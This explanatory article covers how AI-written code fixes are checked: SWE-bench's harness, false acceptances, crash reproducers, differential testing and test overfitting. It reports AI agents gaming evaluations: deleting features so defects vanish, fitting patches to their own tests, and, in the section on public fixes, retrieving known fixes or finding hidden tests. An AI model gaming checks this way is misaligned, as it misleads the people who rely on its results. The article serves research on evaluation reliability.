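# Checking AI-written code fixes: running them, proving them and having people judge them

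## What a code fix can be checked against

A bug is a fault that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A patch is a proposed change to the program's source code, in this case one meant to remove a bug. For most of the history of software, people wrote patches and other people checked them. Language models now write many patches, quickly and cheaply, so more of the work is deciding which ones are right. A patch can be checked against a test, a mathematical statement of what the program should do, a recording of the program running, or the opinion of someone who knows the code. Software testers have worried since the 1970s about where such judgments come from and how far to trust them.

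### One bug, from report to verdict

Django, a free Python toolkit for building websites, limits usernames to letters, digits and a few symbols. It used to enforce this with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the start of the text, the middle part lists the permitted characters and `$` marks the end. Robert Grosse told the developers, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that `$` in Python also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. Django therefore accepted "alice" followed by a line break, which looks the same as "alice" on most screens. Grosse suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead, because `\Z` matches only at the very end.

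A report like this is called an issue, and the maintainers, who run the project and decide what goes into its code, decide what to do about it. A contributor wrote a patch for Grosse's issue and opened a pull request, which formally asks the maintainers to merge a patch and has a page for discussing it. The patch came with tests. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A harness is the software that builds the program, runs the tests and records which passed. A reviewer complained that the tests left out a line break at the *start* of a username. The contributor found that `^` and `\A` both reject such a name under Django's settings, and went back to `^` while keeping `\Z`. The developers closed the issue as fixed, and Django's published source code now contains `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

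A coding agent, which does most of this by itself, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it submits a patch. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow a project's rules, gives the agent fairly typical instructions: to get the existing tests running, write a short script that reproduces the bug, make a small change, rerun the script and the related tests, and submit the change with a pull-request description. Agents have also worked on Grosse's bug, which is one of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises one run in which the agent found the right file, edited two lines, using `\A` and `\Z` as Grosse had, then wrote and ran its own check but didn't delete its scratch files.

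A character-by-character comparison of that change with the developers' version would show a mismatch, even though the two patterns accept exactly the same usernames. Such mismatches are common. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches that its authors considered correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' own. The agent's own check isn't a safe substitute for the developers' fix either, because the same model wrote the patch and the check, and if it misread the issue, both may contain the same mistake.

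### Four places a verdict can come from

Testing a program means giving it an input and observing what it does. Computers can readily produce inputs, but it is harder to know what the program should have done with them. Testers call whatever settles that question an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and defines an oracle as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The function may be partial, meaning that it gives no answer for some sequences. The survey sorts 694 publications by the source of the answer: 317 concern specifications, 245 concern oracles that testers derive from something else, 76 concern general rules such as "must not crash", and 56 concern ways of coping when no automatic oracle exists and a person has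 to judge.

A specification is a statement of what the program must do. For Django's usernames, it could be a single line of logic: accept a text if and only if it has at least one character and every character is on the permitted list. Barr and colleagues also count assertions as specifications. These are conditions that programmers place at particular points in the code and that the computer checks as the program runs. An assertion that the validator rejects "alice" plus a line break specifies the correct behaviour for that one input. Most projects have thousands of these partial specifications and no full one. Even a full specification can omit behaviour that matters, or be too abstract to compare easily with the program's output.

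A derived oracle takes the expected behaviour from another source, most often an older version of the program. Django's old validator was right about nearly every username, so a tester could run the old and new versions on a million names and look for differences. But the old version wrongly accepts names ending in a line break, so it can't supply the right answer for those. The expected behaviour can also come from a program that another team wrote independently. Research on automatic repair often uses the reference patch, which is the fix the developers merged. A derived oracle can also be a relation between two runs, which testers call a metamorphic relation. For example, whenever the validator accepts a name, it should reject the same name with a line break added. A tester can check that without knowing the right answer for any particular name.

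Other rules hold for almost any program, such as not crashing, freezing or writing outside its own memory. A tool can watch for these failures on any input, which is why security researchers can learn something by feeding programs random data. Barr and colleagues call these rules implicit oracles. An implicit oracle would not have caught Grosse's bug, because Django accepted the bad username without any sign of trouble. The rules also have exceptions, since a crash may be the result the user wants from a system built to find crashes.

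The remaining option is to have people judge the fix. Grosse acted as a human oracle by stating what the username pattern was for and noticing that it did something else. People can draw on conventions and expectations that nobody wrote down, but their time is expensive, and they take longer to judge randomly generated nonsense inputs than realistic ones. They also approve fixes that do not work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, looked at 30 fixes that maintainers had merged and found that nine brought no significant speed-up or made the program slower.

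Real checks on patches mix these sources, and a test suite can contain most of them. The new test for a bug contains an assertion, while a regression test (one that passed before the fix and must still pass after it) checks that the patched code still does what the old version did. A crash reproducer, which is an input or small program that triggers a reported crash, needs only the rule that the program must not crash. A proof relies on a formal specification, written in logic that a machine can check, and covers every input the specification describes, not just the few that somebody tried. A screen recording shows what the program did but doesn't show whether that was correct, so a person, or a model in the person's place, has to watch it and decide. Maintainers who review a patch are also human oracles, but they usually read the code, which lets them reason about inputs that nobody ran.

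### Passing the tests and being correct

In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner describes oracles as heuristics that help people decide but sometimes point to the wrong decision. Program repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct if the patched program does what it should for every input it has to handle.

A finite set of tests checks only some of the cases a fix must handle. Django has two username validators, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets, and both contained the faulty pattern. If the tests had tried the line break only on the first validator, a patch that repaired the first and ignored the second would have passed them, making it plausible but wrong. Wu and colleagues add that inferring correctness from plausibility also assumes that the tests' expected results are right and that the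 harness ran everything properly. Benchmarks often treat plausible patches as correct anyway. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench counts a patch as correct if the chosen test files pass.

A false acceptance is when a check passes a wrong patch, and a false rejection is when it fails a correct one. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives an example of a false rejection, again from Django. The task was to deprecate a small feature called `length_is`, meaning to warn users that it would be removed. The tests required one exact wording of the warning, which the task description never mentioned. A patch that gave the right kind of warning in other words would have failed.

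Some invented numbers make the two errors easier to keep apart. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct, and a check sorts them like this:

| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 54 | 10 (false acceptances) | 64 |
| Check rejects | 6 (false rejections) | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The check accepts 10 of the 40 wrong patches, a false acceptance rate of 25%, and rejects 6 of the 60 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. Someone who merges every accepted patch will care more about the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which is 10 of 64, or about 16%. That share depends on the agent as well as the check. If a weaker agent produced only 20 correct patches in 100, a check with the same two error rates would accept 18 correct patches and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted patches would be wrong.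 To interpret a published error rate, a reader therefore needs to know what it is a percentage of.

Barr and colleagues state the two errors formally by comparing a real oracle, *D*, with a ground truth, *G*, an oracle that is always right but that nobody has except in trivial cases. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), meaning it never accepts bad behaviour, and complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), meaning it never rejects good behaviour. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both. Each *a* is a single stretch of behaviour, but a correct patch must behave well on every input, so even a sound oracle will accept a wrong patch if nobody runs an input that breaks it.

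Running more tests can reduce false acceptances, but it can also increase false rejections. Wu and colleagues point out that, with a fixed set of patches and tests that behave the same way every time, extra tests can only shrink the accepted group. They therefore can't add false acceptances or remove false rejections, and they will add false rejections if they require details like the wording of a warning.

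### GenProg and the patches that deleted things

The worry about plausible patches is older than language models that write code, and much of it goes back to a repair program called GenProg. GenProg searches for a fix by randomly deleting statements in the faulty program, inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program, or replacing one statement with another. Most of the edits fall on statements that the failing tests reach and the passing tests do not. GenProg scores each candidate by the tests it passes, with double weight on those that expose the bug, then recombines and mutates the better candidates until one passes every test. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source C programs and reported repairs for 55 of them, at an average cost of $7.32 each.

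Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran GenProg's 414 patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Only 110 produced the right output on the tests originally used to accept them. Five were correct, and those five fixed two of the 105 bugs.

Most of the others passed because of faults in the harness. Many of the bugs were in the PHP interpreter, which runs PHP code, and PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP. The harness ran that script on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change how its own test behaved. The harness then checked only part of the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, and counted zero as a pass. If the patched interpreter crashed halfway through the script, that part could still be zero, and the patch would pass. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of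 the 78 test scripts checked the exit code but not the image.

Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches amounted to a single deletion, or to a single early exit that skipped some code. In a typical case, a safety check fired when it should not have. The test suite covered the false alarm but had no test in which the check should fire, so removing the check passed every test. In libtiff, this reopened a known security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18.

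Some of these authors had built competing repair systems, and their tone is sharp. Still, they wrote a test exposing the fault in each plausible but incorrect GenProg patch, so their verdicts are hard to dispute. When they repaired the harness, added those tests and reran GenProg on the bugs it had got wrong, it produced 13 new patches, all plausible but incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found none. The better checks eliminated the false acceptances but led to no new correct fixes, perhaps because GenProg's search could rarely reach one.

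*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes how program repair has since moved from searches like GenProg's to agents that run on language models. These agents still sometimes delete code instead of fixing it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects, mostly breaches of a project's own rules, in 25 pull requests and had agents review and repair each pull request five times. The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, got rid of the defects in 100 of 125 runs when it worked without outside help. In 44 of those 100 runs, it did so by removing the new feature, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. A check that looked only for the planted defects would have counted all 100 runs as repairs. Wynter's company sells a checker that the study offers as a remedy, and the agents could not compile the code or run tests, so the number of removals may be higher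 than it would be in everyday use.

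## Running the fixed program against tests

SWE-bench, the benchmark that includes Grosse's username bug, evaluates a patch by running the patched program against tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Later benchmarks copy or vary this procedure. Researchers who repair security flaws often check only whether the program still crashes. Both methods give a clear yes or no, but how reliable a yes is depends on exactly what was run and who had seen the tests beforehand.

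### How SWE-bench reaches a verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each one, they used the edits to files with a word like "test" in their path as the task's tests, and the remaining edits as the reference patch. They ran those test files before and after applying the reference patch. A test that failed before and passed after is a fail-to-pass test, while one that passed both times serves as a regression test. They dropped tasks with no fail-to-pass test. They also dropped tasks whose tests used functions that the reference patch had introduced, because nobody could guess their names from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

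An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and returns a patch. The harness then takes these steps:

1. It restores the repository to the version that the developers started from and discards any other changes.
2. It activates an environment with the Python version and libraries that this release of the project needs, then builds and installs the project.
3. It adds the developers' tests.
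4. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch doesn't fit the code, the harness trims and renumbers the patch file and tries again.
5. It runs the test files that the developers' pull request changed, which contain both the fail-to-pass tests and the regression tests, and saves the log.
6. It looks up each of those tests in the log. The task counts as resolved only if every one of them passed.

The harness ignores tests that the reference patch broke or left failing, since even the developers' own fix doesn't pass them. It counts a test that is missing from the log as a failure, which guards against mistaking a crash halfway through a test script for a pass, as GenProg's harness could.

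A program can pass its tests on one computer and fail them on another that has different libraries, so SWE-bench now runs each task in a Docker container, which packages the project with the system files and libraries it needs. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* also explains how to submit the reference patch, which is the developers' own fix, as if an agent had written it. If that patch fails, something is wrong with the setup, and an agent's correct patch would probably have failed too.

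The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. A patch that passes 51 of those 52 tests gets the same verdict as a patch that does nothing. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that partial fixes, patches that break something else and patches that don't apply count equally as failures.

The harness's own records are more detailed. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, they separate patches that failed their tests from cases with no result, for instance because a container never started or the run took too long. They also mark failures that the environment probably caused, but leave them in the totals. The harness saves each verdict under the name of the run, so anyone who reuses an old run name for a new patch to the same task gets the old patch's verdict.

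### What a pass shows

If an agent's patch for the username bug passes, the fail-to-pass tests show that Django now correctly handles, by the developers' standard, the usernames they chose to test. The regression tests show that the other behaviour checked in the same files still works. Both results come from one run in one environment.

Passing the tests doesn't show how the program handles other inputs. It also doesn't show whether the rest of the project still works, because the harness runs only the test files that the developers changed. A patch that fixed usernames but broke password resets would pass if the password reset tests were in another file. Even a test that runs the changed lines may not check their results. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage, which records whether a test reached a line, from the assertion, which determines whether a wrong result makes the test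 fail. They add that a fail-to-pass test may check only one example of what users needed, or may depend on a detail of the reference patch. Audits of SWE-bench have found wrong patches that passed and correct ones that failed.

Most projects also check changes in ways other than testing. When a contributor opens a pull request, an automatic workflow called continuous integration (CI) typically installs the libraries, builds the project, checks the formatting, scans the code for likely mistakes and runs the tests. For *CI-Repair-Bench*, Muna, Rafi and Chen (2026) collected 567 failures of such workflows from 103 Python projects and accepted a repair only if every job in the failed workflow then succeeded. The best of four models repaired 18.9% of the failures. Models often fixed formatting and style errors but rarely fixed problems with libraries or the environment.

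SWE-bench prepares the environment in advance and runs only tests, so a patch could pass the benchmark and still fail the project's CI because of a badly formatted line. The 18.9% doesn't measure how often that happens, because Muna and colleagues started from workflows that had already failed for various reasons.

### When the bug is a crash

Crashes are easier to check for than most bugs because nobody has to work out what the program should have done. A patch passes this check if the input that crashed the original program no longer crashes the patched one.

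Some studies check fixes only by compiling them and running tests. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to patch 15 real security flaws in Java programs and 41 artificial variants of them. They counted a patch as successful if it compiled and passed the exploit tests. Each test fails on the vulnerable version, with an error, a timeout or a failed assertion, and passes on the developers' fixed version.

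The trouble is that a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug. It can switch off the feature that crashed, or make an exception for the one input in the reproducer. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, therefore put each patch through four phases:

1. **Build.** The harness compiles the patched project.
2. **Crash reproducer.** It runs the reproducer ten times, because some crashes don't happen on every run, and fails the patch if any run ends in a crash related to the flaw. An ordinary error message, such as one rejecting an invalid input, doesn't count as a crash.
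3. **Regression tests.** It runs the tests that the project already had.
4. **Developer's test.** It adds the test that the developers wrote to go with their own fix, and runs the suite again.

The developer's test comes from the same kind of source as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. It usually runs the program on inputs close to the one that caused the crash, to check that the fix deals with the cause and leaves the feature working.

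Le and colleagues assembled 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects: 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. They included a bug only if the developers' own patch passed all four phases. They then had three Claude models try to fix every bug, using the same agent software and instructions.

| Model | Passes crash reproducer | Passes regression tests | Passes developer's test | Passes reproducer but fails developer's test |
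|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 patches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 patches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 patches |

Opus 4.7's patches passed the crash reproducer on nearly all of the benchmark, but about a third of the patches that passed the reproducer failed the developer's test. The regression tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones, since about 95% of each model's patches passed them, including most of those that failed the developer's test.

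Some of those 33 patches may be correct, because a developer's test can be too narrow. Someone has to look at what the test checks to tell whether a particular rejection is fair. Le and colleagues treat a pass as evidence that a patch matches the maintainers' intentions, not as proof that it is correct. They left out bugs whose fix came without a useful test, so their set probably favours well-maintained projects.

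### Two patches for one PHP crash

PHP's `range()` function makes a list of the values between two end points, so `range(1, 4)` gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. It can also make a list of letters, so it has to decide whether to treat its two arguments as numbers or as text. PHP has an internal code number for each type of value. In the faulty version, if either argument had a code at least as high as the one for text, `range()` added the two codes. It treated the arguments as numbers if the sum was less than twice the code for text, and as text otherwise.

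Some mixed pairs of arguments can also reach that total. Le and colleagues give `range(9.9, [])`, with a decimal number and an empty list, as the call that crashed. PHP treated the arguments as text and crashed when it tried to read a value that wasn't text.

Le and colleagues compare two ways to fix this. The developers replaced the sum with a direct check for mixed arguments. A more defensive patch keeps the sum and adds a guard just before the dangerous line, so that `range()` stops with an error if either argument isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing regression tests.

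The two fixes differ on `range(9.9, '0')`, where the quotation marks make the second argument text. PHP is supposed to convert that text to the number 0 and count down from 9.9 in steps of one, ending at 0.9. It does so with the developers' patch, but with the guard the call produces an error. The developers' test makes this call and checks that it returns exactly the right list, so the developers' patch passes and the guard fails.

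That rejection seems fair, because the guard stops the crash by refusing a call that ought to work. *Define proper semantics for range() function* (Banyard, 2023), a proposal that PHP's developers adopted for version 8.3, describes `range()` as a function for whole numbers, decimal numbers and text. It is therefore meant to accept a decimal number and a numeral in quotation marks.

Both patches would have passed a check that used only the crash reproducer and the existing regression tests. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that three, SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix, rely on the crash reproducer alone.

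### Fuzzing and comparison with the developers' fix

A developer's test covers only a few inputs. Fuzzing can test many more by feeding a program random data. In April 2025 Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 crashes that fuzzing had found in C and C++ programs. Meta's patch generator checks each patch by building the program and rerunning the input that crashed it. If a patch passes, Meta fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes and then uses differential testing to compare it with the developers' fixed version.

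The harness compares the two versions' internal values as well as their results. A debugger pauses each version after the patched code has run and lists the arguments, return values and local variables. Because the model and the developers may have changed different functions, the harness compares the versions at a point further up the chain of function calls that both pass through. It ignores values that vary from run to run. The method has some gaps. If both versions time out, the harness counts them as behaving alike, and for some bugs the crashing input never reached the comparison point in the developers' version.

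Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler bugs. Each model produced patches that built and stopped the crash for around 60% of the bugs, but only 5–11% of the bugs got a patch that also passed the fuzzing and the comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped the crash for 69 bugs (61.1%), but only six of its patches (5.3%) passed every check. These results are weak evidence of how well current agents perform, because the models are now old and the patch generator could rewrite only one of the functions named in the crash report, even if the cause was elsewhere.

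The manual review that Meta carried out is more useful for judging the checks themselves. Security experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick, all of which had stopped the crash and survived the fuzzing:

| | Experts judged correct | Experts judged wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison accepts | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Comparison rejects | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 5 | 39 | 44 |

Only five of the 44 patches were correct. Fuzzing looks for crashes, so a patch that disables a feature can pass it as easily as it passes the reproducer. The comparison with the developers' version caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches and accepted the other seven, a false acceptance rate of 18%. Those seven were more than half of the 12 patches it accepted, because so few patches were correct. It rejected none of the correct patches, but five is too few to estimate its false rejection rate with much confidence.

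The comparison also needs a reference patch, which doesn't exist for a bug that nobody has fixed. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish between auditing a benchmark, where the developers' fix is available, and checking a patch for an open issue. For an open issue, maintainers have to rely on sources such as the written requirements, the existing tests and their own review.

### Tests the agent has seen

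Meta's patch generator could rerun the crashing input as often as needed, and it revised the patch until the crash went away. It had no access to the fuzzing or the comparison. Meta noticed that patches that only hid the crash became more common when the model had to retry within the same attempt.

Wu and colleagues consider the distinction between visible and held-back tests the most important one in judging a test result. A visible test is one that influenced the patch, while a held-back test is not used until the system has made its final choice. If a system runs 40 patches against a test and submits one that passes, they count that test as visible even if its code was hidden, because its results influenced the choice of patch.

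Le and colleagues measured what happens when an agent can see the crash reproducer. For the 62 bugs in Go, the reproducer was a short program that showed which function crashed and how to call it. Sonnet 4.0 produced 43 patches that passed the reproducer when it couldn't see the program, and 59 when the program was in its instructions. But the number of patches that passed the developer's test, which the agent never saw, rose only from 26 to 30. For the C and C++ bugs, the reproducer was mostly a file of raw data, and giving the agent access to it changed neither number.

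Issues rarely come with tests, so many repair systems write their own. These tests can help a model notice that its patch doesn't work. But if the model misreads the issue, it may build the same mistake into both the patch and the test, as with the agent's own check on the username bug. A model that thought only Django's plain-English validator needed fixing would fix and test only that one, and the test would pass with the other validator still broken.

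*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that pass a model's own tests fail the developers' tests. The same model wrote both the patch and the test for each of 449 SWE-bench tasks. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the model's test, 50 failed the developers' hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. The study did not determine how often the patch was at fault and how often the tests were, and newer models may do better.

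One of their examples is about how Django displays JSON, a common format for structured data. On read-only admin pages, Django showed `{"foo": "bar"}` with single quotation marks, which isn't valid JSON. The model wrote a test for that example, and its first patch failed it. The model then revised the patch so that Django converted the value to JSON and, if the conversion failed, showed the placeholder it uses for empty values. The revised patch passed the model's test but failed the developers' tests, which also included a value that can't be converted to JSON. Django should have displayed that value in Python's own notation, but it showed the placeholder.

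The issue, as Ahmed and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention values like that, so the model could not have known exactly what the developers wanted. Still, hiding somebody's data behind a placeholder is a poor solution, and a test that repeated the issue's one example could not expose the problem.

That revision came from an experiment in which the models could rewrite the patch or the test up to 15 times. After revision, 22 more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the model's own tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden ones. The net gain was only five resolved tasks, because one of the other eight patches had already been correct and two other tasks went from resolved to unresolved. Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test from the model and telling it only whether the patch had passed. This time 14 more patches passed, but eight of them failed the hidden tests, so even pass-or-fail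 feedback led the model to write patches that satisfied its test without fixing the bug properly.

Model-written tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce issues, in which researchers used such tests to filter patches. The benchmark accepted 47.8% of the patches that passed the filter, but the filter discarded four-fifths of the patches the benchmark would have accepted.

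One way to catch a bad test is to run it on several versions of the program. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of the mistakes models make when repairing code, counts a model's test as valid only if it fails on the buggy program and passes on the developers' fixed version. It isn't enough for the test to pass on the model's own patch. Like Meta's comparison, this method works only when the developers have already fixed the bug.

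Showing the model the developers' own tests for the bug avoids the problem of a misread issue, but those tests don't cover everything either. When Ahmed and colleagues tried this, 13 of the 223 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the revealed tests broke regression tests, as did 22 of the 194 from GPT-4o.

### What to record about a verdict

Whether the agent saw the tests is part of the first of five things that Wu and colleagues want researchers to record about every verdict on a patch. They call the full set an evidence profile. A SWE-bench verdict would look roughly like this:

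| Part of the profile | What it records | For a SWE-bench verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests and when, and what the agent saw of the tests or their results | The developers wrote them for their own fix, and the agent isn't supposed to see them |
| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours the tests cover | Usually one test for the bug and about 50 for existing behaviour |
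| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from, and whether they share a source with the patch | The developers' assertions, which the reference patch satisfies |
| Execution integrity | Software versions, the harness, skipped tests, errors and repeated runs | A container with prepared libraries, where a missing test counts as a failure |
| Label adjudication | How someone decided that the result means "correct" or "wrong", and what happened to doubtful cases | Passing all the required tests counts as correct, with no further review |

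The profile doesn't produce a score, and Wu and colleagues warn that strong evidence in one part doesn't automatically make up for weak evidence in another. A large test suite, for example, is little help if the harness misreads the results. Wu and colleagues have not yet measured whether different people would fill in the profile the same way.

Le and colleagues describe a failure of execution integrity that leads to false rejections. In Fiber, a toolkit for building websites in Go, an agent fixed the bug correctly and then improved an existing test to cover it. The developers had rewritten the same test in their own fix. The harness could not add the developers' version because the two sets of edits conflicted, so it recorded a failure without running the new test. Such conflicts occurred in about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files to their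 original state before adding the developers' test.

Another fault came from the agent software. Claude Code used a second model to check whether each command was safe before running it. The harness wasn't set up to reach that model, so every command started about two minutes late. On a large project that needed many commands, an agent could run out of time and appear unable to fix the bug.

### When the fix is already public

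Benchmarks like SWE-bench use bugs that have already been fixed, so the developers' fix is usually online. It may also be in the project's version history, if the copy given to the agent includes changes made after the bug report. An agent that finds the fix can copy it, and the harness will record a pass.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes Cursor's 2026 audit of how often this happens. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, on a related benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. Another model was given each issue and a record of everything the agent did, but not whether the patch had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most of these fixes came from the public web, and some came from the later version history.

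Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for downloads of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 points at its highest setting, while Opus 4.8 lost 9.1.

Opus 4.8 could probably have fixed many of the bugs without looking up the answer. If 63% of its successes came from retrieved fixes, that is about 55 of every 100 tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed off the sources. Assuming the restrictions made little difference to the other tasks, the model could still produce a passing patch for roughly three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up.

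A copied fix isn't a false acceptance, because the developers merged the same change and a user with that bug would probably be glad to have it. But copying makes the score less reliable for predicting how well the agent will do on a bug that nobody has fixed. In a few runs, however, agents found the hidden tests. That can lead to false acceptances, because an agent that knows the expected results can write a patch that produces them without fixing the underlying fault.

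The 63% figure depends on the auditing model's judgement, but the fall in scores does not. Cursor has a stake in the subject because it promotes a benchmark it built from private code, though the audit also reflects badly on Cursor's own model. The size of the effect depends on the instructions given to the agents. Jain reports that agents tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

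Several groups have closed off these sources. SWE-bench removed later history from its containers after Cursor had downloaded the copies used in its study. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs agents on a 500-task subset of the benchmark, without network access and in containers that hold no history from after the issue. Le and colleagues go further and keep the reference patch and the developer's test where the agent can't read them, after an agent in an earlier version of their harness found and copied the patch.

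None of this helps if the fix was in the model's training data. Benchmark designers can reduce that risk by using bugs that developers fixed after the model's training ended. But Wu and colleagues point out that new bugs may be harder or easier than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself show that the model had memorised the old fixes.

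## Wrong fixes that pass the tests and correct fixes that fail them

To find out how often a benchmark's tests are wrong, researchers need another way to check patches that have already passed or failed them. Some start with patches that passed and look for an input that makes the patched program misbehave. Others start with tasks that strong models keep failing and ask engineers whether the tests are fair. Both methods have found many errors in SWE-bench and its successors.

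Much of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset mentioned earlier. OpenAI released it in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. These reviewers missed the errors described below.

### Finding inputs on which two patches differ

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* first checked patches against the test files that SWE-bench leaves out. The researchers took 877 patches that three coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and ran every test file in each project. Excluding failures that concerned only code formatting, they found that 68 patches, or 7.8%, had broken something. One changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor between pages. The patch passed the tests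 in the files that the developers had edited but failed a test in another file because Django's existing decoder couldn't handle the new encoding.

The 7.8% is a share of the patches that had already passed, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of "all patches" and later papers have quoted it just as loosely. The figure also leaves out any wrong patch that passes every test the developers wrote.

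To look for those, the researchers built PatchDiff, a tool for differential testing. Like Meta's harness, it runs the agent's version and the developers' version on the same inputs. The difficulty is in choosing the inputs, since most inputs to a large program never reach the code that changed. PatchDiff takes these steps:

1. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
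2. It runs the project's own tests and records each chain of function calls that leads from a test to a function that either patch changed.
3. From each chain it picks out the first function that isn't part of the tests. It keeps up to ten of these functions and prefers short chains, because a model can more easily work out how to affect the changed code through them.
4. It shows GPT-4o mini both patches, the surrounding code and an example of each chain. The model has to write a test of the chosen function that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It makes ten attempts per function and can revise tests that fail with both patches.
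5. It runs each promising test 20 times on each version. It keeps the test only if it passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The developers' full test suites had missed 215 of these. The researchers also tried two standard test generators, which are designed to run as much of the code as possible, on 133 of the patches. The generators found no differences, while PatchDiff found differences for 56 of the 133.

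One of the differences involved SymPy, a Python library for algebra that lets users switch off automatic simplification when they create a point on a plane. With simplification off, creating the ordinary point (1, 2) raised an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. An agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary numbers whenever simplification was off, and the patch passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test used a point with an imaginary coordinate. The reference patch correctly rejected it, but the agent's patch accepted it.

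That patch was clearly wrong, but a patch can differ from the reference patch without being wrong. The researchers therefore sampled 77 of the 260 patches and judged each by reading the issue, the test results and both versions of the code.

| Check | Patches examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All of the developers' tests | 877 that passed SWE-bench's tests | 68 failed (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff | The same 877 | 260 behaved differently from the reference patch (29.6%) |
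| Human judgement | 77 of those 260 | 22 wrong (28.6%), 4 correct (5.2%), 51 undecided (66.2%) |

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. Another six fixed the bug only for some inputs. Of the four correct patches, two differed from the reference patch only because the developers had made unrelated changes in the same pull request. The other two differed only on inputs that the program was never meant to handle.

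The researchers could not decide about the remaining 51 because the issues didn't specify what the program should do. For example, users of the charting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file, because each figure contained a link to the window that displayed it. An agent's patch dropped the link, so a reloaded figure had none, while the developers' fix kept the link available after loading. The person who reported the issue had asked only for saving to work, so both patches arguably met the request.

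If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the developers' full test suites, though PatchDiff found no difference. Together, these are about 97 of the 877 patches, or 11%, and the paper estimates that they inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. These figures count none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the real share could be much higher.

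### Adding tests to the benchmark

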